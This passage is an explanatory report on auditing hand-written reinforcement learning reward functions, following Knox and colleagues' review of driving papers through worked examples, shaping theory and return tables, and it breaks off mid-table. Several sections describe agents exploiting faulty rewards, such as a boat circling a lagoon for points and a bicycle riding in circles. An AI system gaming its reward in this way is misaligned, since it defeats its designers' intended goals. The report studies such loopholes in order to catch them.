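# Audits and sanity checks of published reinforcement learning reward functions

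## What a reward function is and what an audit of one examines

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting and receiving a number after each action. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that makes their sum as large as possible. Researchers often write this rule by hand and print it in their papers, so others can audit it. An audit checks whether the rule gives the highest totals to the behaviour its designer wants. The best-known audit, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), first appeared as a preprint in 2021 and came from a group at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI. The group examined 19 papers and found that most of the reward functions whose totals they could estimate gave a higher total to a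 drive ending in a collision than to leaving the car parked.

### The terms, on one small drive

In a simple example, a car drives on a grid of streets toward a destination ten blocks due east. The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, which here means the positions of the car and the traffic around it. An action is what the agent does in one time step, and this car can move one block in any of four directions or wait. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is one complete run of states and actions, such as a single drive. Driving researchers mostly treat their task as a series of episodes, which are runs that end, and the designer must decide what terminates one. In this example, an episode ends when the car arrives or hits something, or after sixty steps.

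The reward function takes a state, an action and the state that follows, and gives a number. Suppose the designer pays 10 for arriving, −10 for a collision and 0 for every other step. The return, written G, is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

A drive that arrives has a return of 10, and one that ends in a collision has a return of −10. Because traffic is unpredictable, one policy can produce many trajectories. Training adjusts the policy to raise their average return, called the expected return. A policy that arrives in nine drives out of ten and collides in the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

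Most researchers also use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward with each step of delay. The discounted return is then r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.99, the reward of 10 for arriving contributes about 9.1 if arrival is on the tenth step and about 5.5 if it is on the sixtieth. Knox and colleagues compute returns without discounting. They follow the usual textbook view that the plain sum is the correct objective for an episodic task, although nearly all the papers they read discounted rewards to help the learning algorithm. The returns in the rest of the example are also plain sums.

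The rule for ending an episode can matter as much as the reward values. If a designer subtracts 1 from the reward above at every step to discourage dawdling, a car stuck in a jam for all sixty steps gets a return of −60, while a car that rams its neighbour on the first step ends the episode with −11. In highway-env's *Rewards*, a documentation page for an open-source driving simulator, the developers forbid negative rewards because an agent with no good trajectory within reach may do best by crashing early. The same note justifies rescaling rewards by claiming that adding a constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged, which the jam example contradicts. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides, Knox explains that the claim holds if all possible trajectories from each state have the same length. Tasks that stop at a goal or a failure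 do not usually meet this condition.

### A ranking of every possible drive

A learning agent gets little information from an occasional 10 points for arriving, so suppose the designer also awards 1 point for every step that brings the car a block nearer to its destination. Each component of a reward function is called an attribute, and this function now has three: arrival, collision and progress. The table gives the returns of five drives before and after the change.

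| Drive | Arrival and collision only | With the progress attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the destination in 10 steps | 10 | 20 |
| Stays parked for 60 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Covers five blocks, then hits another car | −10 | −5 |
| Circles a single block for 60 steps | 0 | 30 |
| Wanders for 50 steps, then goes straight there | 10 | 45 |

The designer probably had the first three drives in mind, and the new reward function ranks them sensibly. But the fourth drive scores higher than all three. On each lap, two of the four steps bring the car nearer and earn a point each, and the car loses no points when it moves away again, so fifteen laps earn 30 points. The last drive scores even higher because half of its fifty wandering steps bring the car nearer, for 25 points, and it then collects the ordinary 20 just as time runs out.

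The reward function ranks these drives even if nobody has thought of them. It assigns a number to every step, so any two sequences of steps can be compared by their sums. Five choices at each of sixty steps allow up to about 10⁴² sequences of actions, of which a designer might picture a dozen. Knox defines a perfectly aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the people with a stake in the task. He adds that this ordering does not depend on learning.

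A perfect optimiser's behaviour is only as good as the ranking it works from. Given the second reward function, it would find the wandering drive every time. A mediocre optimiser might learn to drive straight to the destination and never discover that circling earns more reward, so the designer might think the reward function is fine. A better algorithm can therefore produce worse behaviour with the same reward function.

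### The task metric and the training reward

Designers usually care about some measure of success other than the reward, called the task metric, such as the share of trips that arrive without a collision. They use the reward function to train the policy and the task metric to score the finished policy. A policy can do well on either one and badly on the other. The wandering car completes 100 per cent of its trips but takes six times as long as it should, which the designer would notice only with a metric that includes time.

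Training on the task metric itself is hard because the reward is sparse, meaning that nearly every step yields zero. The version that scores only arrivals and collisions comes close to this. Knox and colleagues point out that much of what makes a real drive good or bad comes at its end. Over minutes or hours, it becomes hard to tell which earlier actions deserve the credit. A ten-minute trip with ten decisions a second contains 6,000 actions before the first non-zero number, and an untrained policy, which acts more or less at random, may never arrive and so never receive one. A dense reward gives informative numbers at most steps, so the policy has feedback to learn from starting in the first minute.

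Simulators come with such attributes built in. *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, the documentation for the driving simulator MetaDrive, describes a default reward that combines progress and speed as a fraction of 80 km/h at each step. At the end of an episode, a single reward or penalty that depends on how the episode terminated replaces these terms. Reward shaping means rewarding behaviour that the designer thinks will help, in addition to rewarding the outcomes wanted, as the progress attribute in the example does.

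A slightly wrong reward can produce very wrong behaviour, contrary to the hope behind shaping. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which an agent moves between three states: a common state with reward 0, where it usually waits a long time, a stepping stone with reward −1 per step, and a goal with a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the states. Suppose the designer changes the stepping stone's reward to M/20 because it leads to the goal. An agent that stays there now collects M/20 at every step, while one that keeps cycling averages only about a fifth of that if the wait in the common state averages a hundred steps. The policy that maximises the altered reward therefore stays on the stepping stone forever, where the true reward is −1 per step, the worst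 possible average. The proof covers only this three-state world. For richer settings, the paper argues informally that the danger arises when the goal is hard to revisit and some unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. This roughly describes a car, which reaches its destination once per trip but can drive round the block all day.

### Two early warnings

Something like the circling car happened in a real experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they recount that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. A year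 later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs of this sort to the form of the added reward and showed which form is safe. A better-known case appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on the score of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and didn't need to finish the course, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later described the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the researchers had added no reward of their own, but had assumed that the game's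 score would stand in for winning. The two accounts differ over whose mistake it was, but in both the reward wrongly ranked circling above finishing the race.

### Three places to look

An auditor can read the reward function, calculate its returns on chosen trajectories, or watch what a policy does after training on it.

Reading the reward function takes the least effort, since it needs little time and no simulator. It can reveal things that the formula leaves out (in the car example, travel time and the passengers' comfort) and attributes that reward a means instead of an outcome. Sometimes the algebra alone reveals a fault. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, starts from a reward that adds a term for driving forward to a term for facing the commanded direction. The tutorial points out that a robot can earn reward from this sum by speeding off the wrong way, so it multiplies the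 terms instead. But the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a robot that faces away from the commanded direction and reverses also earns reward. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the designer minds a robot that drives backwards. Reading therefore involves judgement about what the designer wanted, and it seldom shows how several weighted attributes will balance over a whole drive. It also requires the complete text, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for termination, any of which can alter the ranking.

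To check the balance between attributes, the auditor describes two drives that people would rank without hesitation, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the returns put them in the same order. One reversed pair proves that the reward function is flawed, whichever algorithm is used with it, but does not by itself show how badly. The work is mostly arithmetic, though the auditor may have to assume speeds and distances that the paper does not give. The check can miss flaws if the drives are poorly chosen. An auditor who compared only the first three rows of the table would have found nothing wrong, and agreement on a few pairs is little evidence about the rest of the ranking.

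Training a policy removes the need to guess, because the optimiser does the searching, and it found the lagoon that nobody at OpenAI had thought of. It also takes the most compute, and the results are harder to interpret than they look, since bad behaviour can come from the reward function or from an algorithm that failed to learn. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid, with a shaping reward computed by breadth-first search, a standard way of finding shortest paths. Three of ten runs never learned, and almost every training episode in them ran out of time at 324 steps. In those runs, the episodes that timed out collected more total reward (2.51 to 2.77) than those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). Two of ten runs still never learned after the paper changed the shaping to penalise timeouts more heavily than arrivals, against none with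 the sparse reward. The paper concludes that the per-step shaping did not account for the agents' looping on its own, and leaves the cause open. Ten runs per condition is a small sample, as the paper acknowledges, but the result is a reason to be wary of inferring a reward function's faults from a policy's behaviour.

The approaches can also be combined. If a trained policy produces a trajectory with odd behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest estimating its return and that of a version changed only enough to remove the odd behaviour. If the worse trajectory has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole, meaning that it scores undesired behaviour above desired behaviour.

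### What the textbooks left out

Researchers who wanted to judge a reward function before training long had little written guidance. Knox and colleagues counted four paragraphs in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on how to design a reward when no performance metric is given. The book's advice to reward what one wants achieved, rather than one's ideas about how to achieve it, is sound but does not explain how to check an existing function. O'Reilly's *Rewards*, a short chapter in the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offers a little more. It covers the scale and frequency of rewards and their potential for exploitation, and ends with some simple guidelines. The highway-env developers call choosing a reward that yields realistic driving a challenging problem and say that their project does not address it.

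Knox and his co-authors also looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects, and found none. They found no formal account of how practitioners judge their own reward functions either. Anecdotally, practitioners trained a policy, watched it, and considered what in the reward might have caused any behavior they disliked. In response, the group proposed eight checks, several of which need no training run.

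## Checks made by reading: nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues tried their eight checks on research about autonomous driving. They found 13 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and had appeared, by the time they started, at a leading conference or journal in robotics or machine learning. These were all they could find, and they added six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The 19 papers date from 2017 to 2020, and nine are from 2019.

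Papers seldom include everything an auditor needs. The group therefore chose 10 of the 19 as focus papers and tried to reconstruct the whole task behind each one: the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rules for ending an episode. This usually required detailed correspondence with the paper's authors. An appendix lists the ten tasks in one format, with a dagger beside each fact that came from an author rather than the paper. The tasks include crossing a junction with a blocked view, steering through a crowd of pedestrians, changing lanes on a highway and racing in a rally video game. One of the ten is the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator used to train the agents in several of the others.

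The group says it chose the ten papers arbitrarily. It also examined the other nine closely, but did not track down their missing details because the patterns in the first ten were so consistent. The results for the ten are therefore more reliable than the results for all 19. The sample covers the leading venues of its period thoroughly. But it stops around 2020 and includes only published research, so it leaves out any unpublished reward functions that companies may use on their own vehicles.

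### Flaws and warnings

The table lists the eight checks and the repair the group suggests for each. Failing some of the checks shows a flaw in the reward function, while failing the others is only a warning of a possible one.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Suggested repair | Flaw or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes guidance on how to behave, with no assurance that the guidance is harmless | Define the true reward and the shaping separately and report both returns; switch to a safe method; or remove the shaping | Flaw |
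| Mismatched preference orderings | People agree that one trajectory is better than another, and the returns rank them the other way | Bring the reward into line with the human ranking | Flaw |
| Undesired risk tolerance | The indifference point implies a different tolerance for risk from the one people accept | Bring the risk tolerance into line with theirs | Flaw |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies show a pattern of bad behaviour that the reward encourages | Remove the encouragement | Flaw |
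| Missing attributes | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the reward | Add it | Warning in the preprint, flaw in the journal version |
| Redundant attributes | Two or more attributes measure the same outcome | Remove the overlap | Warning |
| Trial-and-error reward design | The designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better | Use observed behaviour only to measure outcomes better, or to tune a separate shaping reward | Warning |
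| Incomplete problem specification | The paper omits part of the reward function, the termination conditions, the discount factor or the time step | Write out the full specification and the reasons for it | Warning |

The preprint by Knox and colleagues classed four of the checks as flaws and four as warnings. The journal version changed missing attributes from a warning to a flaw. This makes sense because a reward function that ignores something people care about is wrong however its designer arrived at it. Overlapping attributes may still add up to the right total, and a designer who works by trial and error may still end up with a good function, so failing those checks is a reason to examine the function more closely.

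Checking preference orderings and indifference points requires calculating returns. An auditor can apply the other six checks mostly by reading, with a little arithmetic.

### Shaping, and the one form known to be safe

To check for unsafe shaping, the auditor picks out any attribute that rewards a way of driving instead of a result of the drive, then asks whether the designers used a shaping method known to be safe or argued persuasively that their own method is safe. "Safe" here means that the shaping will not harm what the agent learns. It does not refer to accidents.

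The usual guarantee is policy invariance, which means that the same policies are optimal with the shaping and without it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for shaping rewards of a particular form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the destination. A step from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

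where γ is the discount factor. Adding up these extra rewards over a whole drive shows why they do no harm. If the drive passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on to sₙ, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second takes the same amount away. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂), and the third takes that away. Everything between the two ends of the drive cancels in this way, a pattern that mathematicians call telescoping, and the sum comes to

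γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the drive began, so the shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

The designer of the car with a destination ten blocks away gave it 1 point for each step towards the destination, so the car could collect points forever by circling a block. If the points instead come from a potential equal to minus the number of blocks left, and zero once the episode is over, then with no discounting the car still earns 1 point for a step nearer but loses 1 for a step away.

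| Drive | Arrival and collision only | One point per step nearer | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the destination in 10 steps | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Stays parked for 60 steps | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Covers five blocks, then hits another car | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Circles a single block for 60 steps | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Wanders for 50 steps, then goes straight there | 10 | 45 | 20 |

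Every return in the last column is exactly 10 more than in the first, so shaping doesn't change how the drives rank. The parked car gets its extra 10 points all at once, when time runs out and the potential jumps from −10 to 0. The car that crashes halfway earns 5 points on the way and another 5 on impact, when its potential also jumps to 0.

Designers can easily get this last detail wrong. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the method as lending the agent some potential on one step and taking it back on the next. When an episode ends there is no next step, so any potential in the final state stays in the total and can change which policy is best. Suppose the car's designer forgets the rule, so that a car that crashes keeps the points for the blocks it has covered, and the penalty for a collision is only 5. A car that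 covers nine blocks and then crashes gets 9 − 5 = 4, while the parked car gets 0.

Some researchers break the rule on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when the only true reward is for reaching a goal, zero potential at the end gives every failed attempt the same return, however close it came. The paper gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged so that shaping can affect learning speed more strongly. This choice is defensible if the designer states it, and the check on shaping requires such an argument.

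The guarantee also requires the γ in the shaping formula to match the one in the return. If a designer shapes with γ = 0.99 and an auditor then adds up rewards without discounting, a car parked ten blocks away appears to earn −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 points for every step it sits still. The classical result also assumes that the potential stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods and examines which guarantees still hold when the guidance changes during training.

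Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem covers only the total reward over an episode, and the shaping reward for a single step can still favor the wrong action. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example on a grid with lava, using a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal. For an agent halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most about 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the episode ends and the potential jumps to zero. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same discounted total of shaping reward, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. An agent that cannot yet predict later rewards may therefore learn to step into the lava.

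### Thirteen papers with shaping

Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers include reward shaping and that 4 do not. The remaining 2 are arguable. The shaping attributes reward overtaking and keeping a distance from other vehicles. They penalise drifting from the centre of the lane, turning the steering wheel away from straight ahead and, in one case, having the turn signal on. These are all plausible rules of thumb for good driving, but it is easy to think of situations in which each is bad advice.

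Eight of the 13 are focus papers. None of the eight separated its shaping from a true reward, and none discussed policy invariance or any other guarantee. Two acknowledged that they were shaping the reward, and one of those discussed the bad effects. Only three reported the returns of their trained policies. The other five relied on other measures, so a reader who learns that the car often crashed cannot tell whether the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or the reward was consistent with crashing.

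One of the highway papers subtracts 0.01 from the reward whenever the car changes lane. Knox and colleagues object that this discourages the car from moving away from a vehicle or a pedestrian that is behaving unpredictably. The penalty is small: the same reward function gives 1 point for each two-second step and subtracts the car's relative deviation from its desired speed, so a lane change reduces the reward by as much as driving one per cent too slowly for one step. But the function has no collision term to offset even this small penalty, since collisions appear to be impossible in that simulation, so an agent trained on it has a reason to change lanes for speed but not for safety.

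Knox and colleagues distinguish shaping rewards from attributes that belong in the reward by their effect on the overall value of the drive. They anticipate the objection that true attributes can also cause problems. If the designer cares about both fuel costs and collisions, for example, a fuel penalty could make the car less likely to accelerate out of the way of another vehicle. They reply that if fuel has the correct weight, saving it will almost never be worth a collision. An optimiser improves the drive overall when it gives up some of one true attribute to gain more of another, but makes it worse when it gives up true value to collect shaping reward.

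The reply is correct more or less by definition, because the overall value consists of the true attributes combined with the right weights. In practice, the designer isn't given the right weights. A fuel penalty that is a hundred times too large can do the same damage as a bad shaping term, and reading the formula will often not reveal the mistake. The distinction does help in choosing a repair, because a true attribute with a bad weight needs a new weight, while a shaping attribute needs a separate definition and an argument for keeping it.

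The count of 13 also depends on how the group separated outcomes from hints. They made the classification themselves, report no independent second one, and concede that the judgement is subjective when a paper does not discuss shaping. In one of their two arguable cases, the paper penalises distance from the centre of the lane, but its algorithm controls only the low-level steering and receives a command specifying the lane. The other paper encourages the car to keep to the right, as some US states require of drivers who are not overtaking.

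The legal argument could apply to more penalties than the group allows. They list "obeying the law" among the outcomes that a driving reward should measure, yet they classify penalties for overlapping with the opposite-direction lane as shaping. Two of the 13 papers they count as having shaping include such a penalty. One of them, on a system called CIRL, also penalises steering angles that the designers assumed were wrong for the current command, which is shaping on any reading. The other, the CARLA paper, is harder to classify. Still, at least four of the 13 would have to be reclassified before papers with shaping ceased to be a majority. Another team might count 11 or 15, but the finding that shaping was common in this literature would hold.

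### Loopholes, and a race car that kept to the middle

To check for loopholes, the auditor takes a trajectory that contains bad behaviour, edits a copy just enough to remove that behaviour, and compares the returns of the two. Knox and colleagues prefer "loophole" to "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because they think those terms unfairly imply that the agent is to blame for correctly optimising a faulty function.

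Their example from driving comes from the one focus paper that discussed the bad effects of its own shaping. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play World Rally Championship 6, a racing game with realistic physics, from the camera image and the car's speed. They began with a reward from earlier work that depended on speed and on the angle α between the car's heading and the road. The car slid along the guard rail, which is no surprise, because the rail runs parallel to the road. They then added a penalty for the distance d from the middle of the road, so that the reward in each frame became

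R = v(cos α − d)

where v is the speed. The agent quickly learned to stay in the middle. But racing drivers don't stay in the middle. They cut to the inside of a bend so that they can take it faster, and Jaritz and colleagues admit that their agent did not do this, partly because "the car will always try to remain in the track center".

A rough calculation, similar to the loophole check, supports their explanation. Suppose a trajectory in which the agent drove down the middle of a bend is edited so that the car cuts to the inside and goes faster. The reward per frame is proportional to the speed, but the number of frames needed to cover the bend is inversely proportional to it, so the two effects cancel over a fixed stretch of road. Without discounting, the return for the bend depends only on how well the car lines up with the road and how close it stays to the middle, so the faster car on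 the inside scores less. The agent still had a reason to go fast, because Jaritz and colleagues trained it on discounted returns, which favour collecting reward early. But cutting a corner would increase the discounted return only if the gain from the extra speed exceeded the penalty for d.

The case is not quite clear-cut, because Jaritz and colleagues also blame a lack of anticipation in the network, and a car that cannot anticipate a bend will not take the racing line under any reward function. Changing the reward and retraining is a more direct test. They did try two alternatives, one of which penalises distance from the middle only once the car is off the road, and so does not penalise the inside line. However, they were comparing driving styles, not testing for this loophole.

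Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature like the one that led a bicycle to ride in circles. They suspect that trial and error had already removed them, since a designer who sees a car circling a block will change the reward before publishing. Subtle loopholes are harder to spot because they limit performance without dominating it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of driving rewards, says that the eight checks are hard to evaluate, and that checking by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving. This is true of ruling out every loophole, but confirming a suspected one is much easier, because the auditor needs only a single bad trajectory and an edited copy of it. An auditor who has only the published paper, though, depends on its authors to describe their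 agent's bad behaviour as frankly as Jaritz and colleagues did.

### Attributes left out and attributes counted twice

If a reward function leaves out an outcome, that outcome influences what the agent learns only where it affects something the function includes. For example, a function that rewards progress and ignores passenger comfort may produce a car that accelerates and brakes violently, because doing so does not lower the return.

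In the rally game, Jaritz and colleagues gave no penalty for hitting guard rails and other objects, and their trained car hit something 5.44 times per kilometre. Hits became rarer during training because they slow the car down and speed earns reward. The agent was therefore avoiding collisions only to the extent that they slowed it down. That may be acceptable in a game where, as Jaritz and colleagues note, even the best human players hit things.

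For this check, Knox and colleagues aimed to list everything that matters in a drive, and came up with eight things: how far the car gets towards its destination, how long it takes, whether it hits anything, whether it obeys the law, how much fuel it uses, how much it wears out, what the ride is like for passengers and how the drive affects the world outside. They judged that all 10 focus papers left out at least one. Most covered time, collisions and progress in some form. The reward for crossing junctions with a blocked view covers only those three, subtracting 0.01 at every step and 10 for a collision and giving 1 for getting across.

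The group calls this exercise highly subjective, and the paper on driving through crowds illustrates why. Its reward function penalises time and acceleration. One could argue that together these penalties roughly cover fuel consumption, and that the acceleration penalty also covers some of the passengers' experience. But the acceleration penalty does not cover jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, or the fright of a passenger whose car brakes safely but later than a human driver would.

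Because all ten reward functions failed, the check also does little to distinguish the worse ones from the better ones. A study of how to cross one junction can reasonably leave out tyre wear, and almost any research prototype would fail against a list this long. The check is more useful to somebody who wants to reuse one of the functions in a real vehicle, where leaving out an outcome amounts to deciding that it doesn't matter.

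Designers who cannot list every outcome could instead penalise the agent's overall impact on its environment, as Amodei and colleagues propose. Knox and colleagues mention this proposal but warn that it may bring back some of the problems of shaping, presumably because low impact is only a rough sign of good behaviour.

Redundancy is the opposite fault. Suppose a reward function has one penalty for collisions and another for the cost of repairing the car. A collision that dents the car triggers both, so the reward function counts the dent twice. The designer can't simply delete either penalty, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and damage to other property, and the repair penalty also discourages rough driving that wears out the car without hitting anything. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, harm to outside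 objects and damage to the car itself. The designer can then delete the third part, since the repair penalty already covers it.

The group does not report how many papers have redundant attributes, but their description of the CIRL reward suggests how redundancy can mislead a designer. That function subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 100 for overlapping with the opposite-direction lane. A collision happens once, but the lane penalty applies at every step, ten times a second. A car that strays over the line for one second therefore loses 1,000 points, ten times the penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Much of the reason for staying out of the opposite lane is to avoid collisions, so the function penalises the same danger in two ways.

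### Rewards tuned until the agent behaved

In trial-and-error reward design, the designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does, adjusts the function and repeats until satisfied. Knox and colleagues asked each focus paper's authors how they had arrived at their reward. Authors from eight papers answered, and all described some version of this process. They had started with a weighted sum of attributes, then changed the weights or the attributes by hand until the algorithm learned an acceptable policy.

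Jaritz and colleagues are not among the eight, but their published account of the guard rail fits the description. Eight out of eight is striking for so small a group. Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is just as common outside driving, but they give no count for other fields.

Knox and colleagues object on principle to adjusting a reward function until it works, though engineers adjust other things this way all the time. They argue that a reward function is part of the statement of the problem, and that nobody should change a problem to suit one candidate solution. Similarly, an exam would be a poor measure of students if the teacher rewrote the questions until a favourite pupil passed.

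Their practical objection to designing rewards by trial and error is overfitting. The designer tunes the reward function with one algorithm, probably using short training runs to save time, and then trains the final agent for longer. Somebody else may reuse the function with a different algorithm. It might work worse in those settings, where nobody has tested it. If a paper compares several algorithms on the tuned reward, the one used for tuning has an unfair advantage. The group knew of no research on the consequences of trial and error when they wrote, but experiments have since tested the idea.

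The audit allows two kinds of trial and error. Designers may tune a shaping reward if they have defined it separately from the true reward, because shaping is part of the solution, and tuning it does not change the problem. They may also revise the true reward if watching the agent has changed their minds about what they want. For example, a designer who sees a car tailgating may realise that she had not considered how passengers feel about it, and add an attribute for their experience. She should not raise the reward for speed just because the agent is learning slowly.

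The second exception is reasonable but hard to verify. An outsider can't easily tell whether a designer has learned something about her own goals or is adjusting the weights until the results improve, and the designer may not be sure herself. It is therefore better to treat the failure as a warning, and a written record of each change and its reason would help an auditor more than the final formula does.

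### Papers that do not state the whole problem

Only one of the 10 focus papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to write to the authors, who did not always know the missing details. The CARLA paper's first author suspected the discount factor had been 0.99, a typical value for the algorithm. A highway-driving paper's first author could not say how long a time step lasted in simulated seconds, and no longer had the length of the route.

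Such details can change the meaning of a reward even when the printed formula stays the same. The highway function gives up to 1 point per time step for speed, with the full point at 80 km/h, and subtracts 10 for a collision. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, a common default for the simulator's software. At that rate, the collision penalty equals the speed reward for a third of a second at 80 km/h. At 10 steps per second, it would equal the reward for a full second.

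The group conjectures that papers with incomplete specifications are more likely to have faulty rewards, and says that a broader study would be needed to confirm it. Their sample cannot settle the question because it has only one complete paper to compare with nine others. That paper describes CIRL, the system with the 1,000-point lane penalty, so a complete description does not prove that the reward is sound, though it does let a reader find the problem without contacting anyone.

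Most of the driving tasks have a time limit. Even after the correspondence, the group could rarely establish whether the algorithm treated running out of time as a real ending, after which no more reward is possible, or as an interruption of a drive that would have continued. The distinction matters for a car that never leaves its parking space, because its episode can end only when time runs out. The group suspects that most of the limits exist only to keep training manageable, and that the agents correctly did not treat them as endings when learning.

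## Checks made by calculation: when a crash outscores a parked car

Knox and colleagues used a parked car as the yardstick for the two checks that require calculation. The first check compares preference orderings. Take two trajectories, A and B, that people would rank without hesitation, and write G(A) and G(B) for their returns. The reward function agrees with people if

people rank A below B exactly when G(A) < G(B)

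The group adds that a reversed pair implies a serious flaw if people feel strongly about which trajectory is better.

The group first compared two trajectories, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays where its owner parked it. The group presumes that, barring exceptional circumstances, anyone with a stake would rather leave the car parked than send it on a trip certain to end in a collision. The second check adds a third trajectory, in which the car reaches its destination.

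The calculation needs only a few facts, such as the route length, speed and time limit. Where a paper gave too little information to estimate the route length, the group assumed 1 km. They also favored the moving car by assuming that it incurs no avoidable penalties and collects about as much reward as good driving could earn. They did not discount the rewards, which affects some of the results.

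### The CARLA reward, line by line

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, used their simulator to compare three ways of building a self-driving system, one of them reinforcement learning. Their reward has five terms, which Knox and colleagues write as

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δ is the change since the previous step, d is the distance in metres covered towards the goal, and v is the speed in km/h. Collision damage is c, while s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. The group assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, and a crash that does total damage (c = 1) and leaves the car entirely in the opposite lane.

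| Term | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, 1 point per metre | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Speed gained, 0.05 per km/h | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Collision damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with the sidewalk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with the opposite lane | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

The car that crashes keeps its 500 points for progress and loses about 2 points in the accident. All five terms are changes from one step to the next, as in potential-based shaping, but the reward function does not subtract the progress points when the episode ends.

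The damage term looks suspiciously small. Progress earns one point per metre, so wrecking the car lowers the reward by 0.00002 of a point, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues record damage as a number between 0 and 1, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe collision in their list of measurements as cumulative impact, with no unit or upper limit. They also suggest that their agent seldom hit pedestrians because such collisions incur a "large negative reward", but 0.00002 of a point is not large. A designer who chose so small a coefficient probably expected to multiply it by large numbers.

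By a calculation made for this report, the damage figure must exceed about 25 million before the crash scores below the parked car on a 1 km route. If the figure is the momentum of the impact, a 1.5-tonne car at 60 km/h has a momentum of 25,000 in kilograms and metres per second, and would lose half a point. In centimetres per second, the figure is 2.5 million and the car would lose 50 points. Even with the larger penalty, a car that crashed halfway through the shortest task in the training town, where routes average 200 metres, would still be about 51 points ahead of the parked one. The choice of unit therefore greatly changes the size of the penalty but probably doesn't affect the ranking.

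### Nine reward functions

Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for every focus paper except one on highway lane changes, whose simulation appears to make collisions impossible. Two of the rewards concern very short drives. In *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Isele, Rahimi and colleagues trained an agent to get through junctions without traffic signals. In *LeTS-Drive* (2019), Cai and colleagues combined a learned policy with a search over possible futures to steer a car among pedestrians. In *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (2020), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an agent to choose manoeuvres, such as changing lane, for a conventional planner to carry out. The roundabout reward in the table is by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), the highway reward by Min, Kim and Huh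 (2019), and the city reward by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2020).

| Reward function | Route | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Succeeds | Higher of crash and parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LeTS-Drive*, crowds | 40 m | −2,342 (recalculated) | −120 | −31.42 | Parked |
| Isele and colleagues, junctions | 20 m | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Parked |
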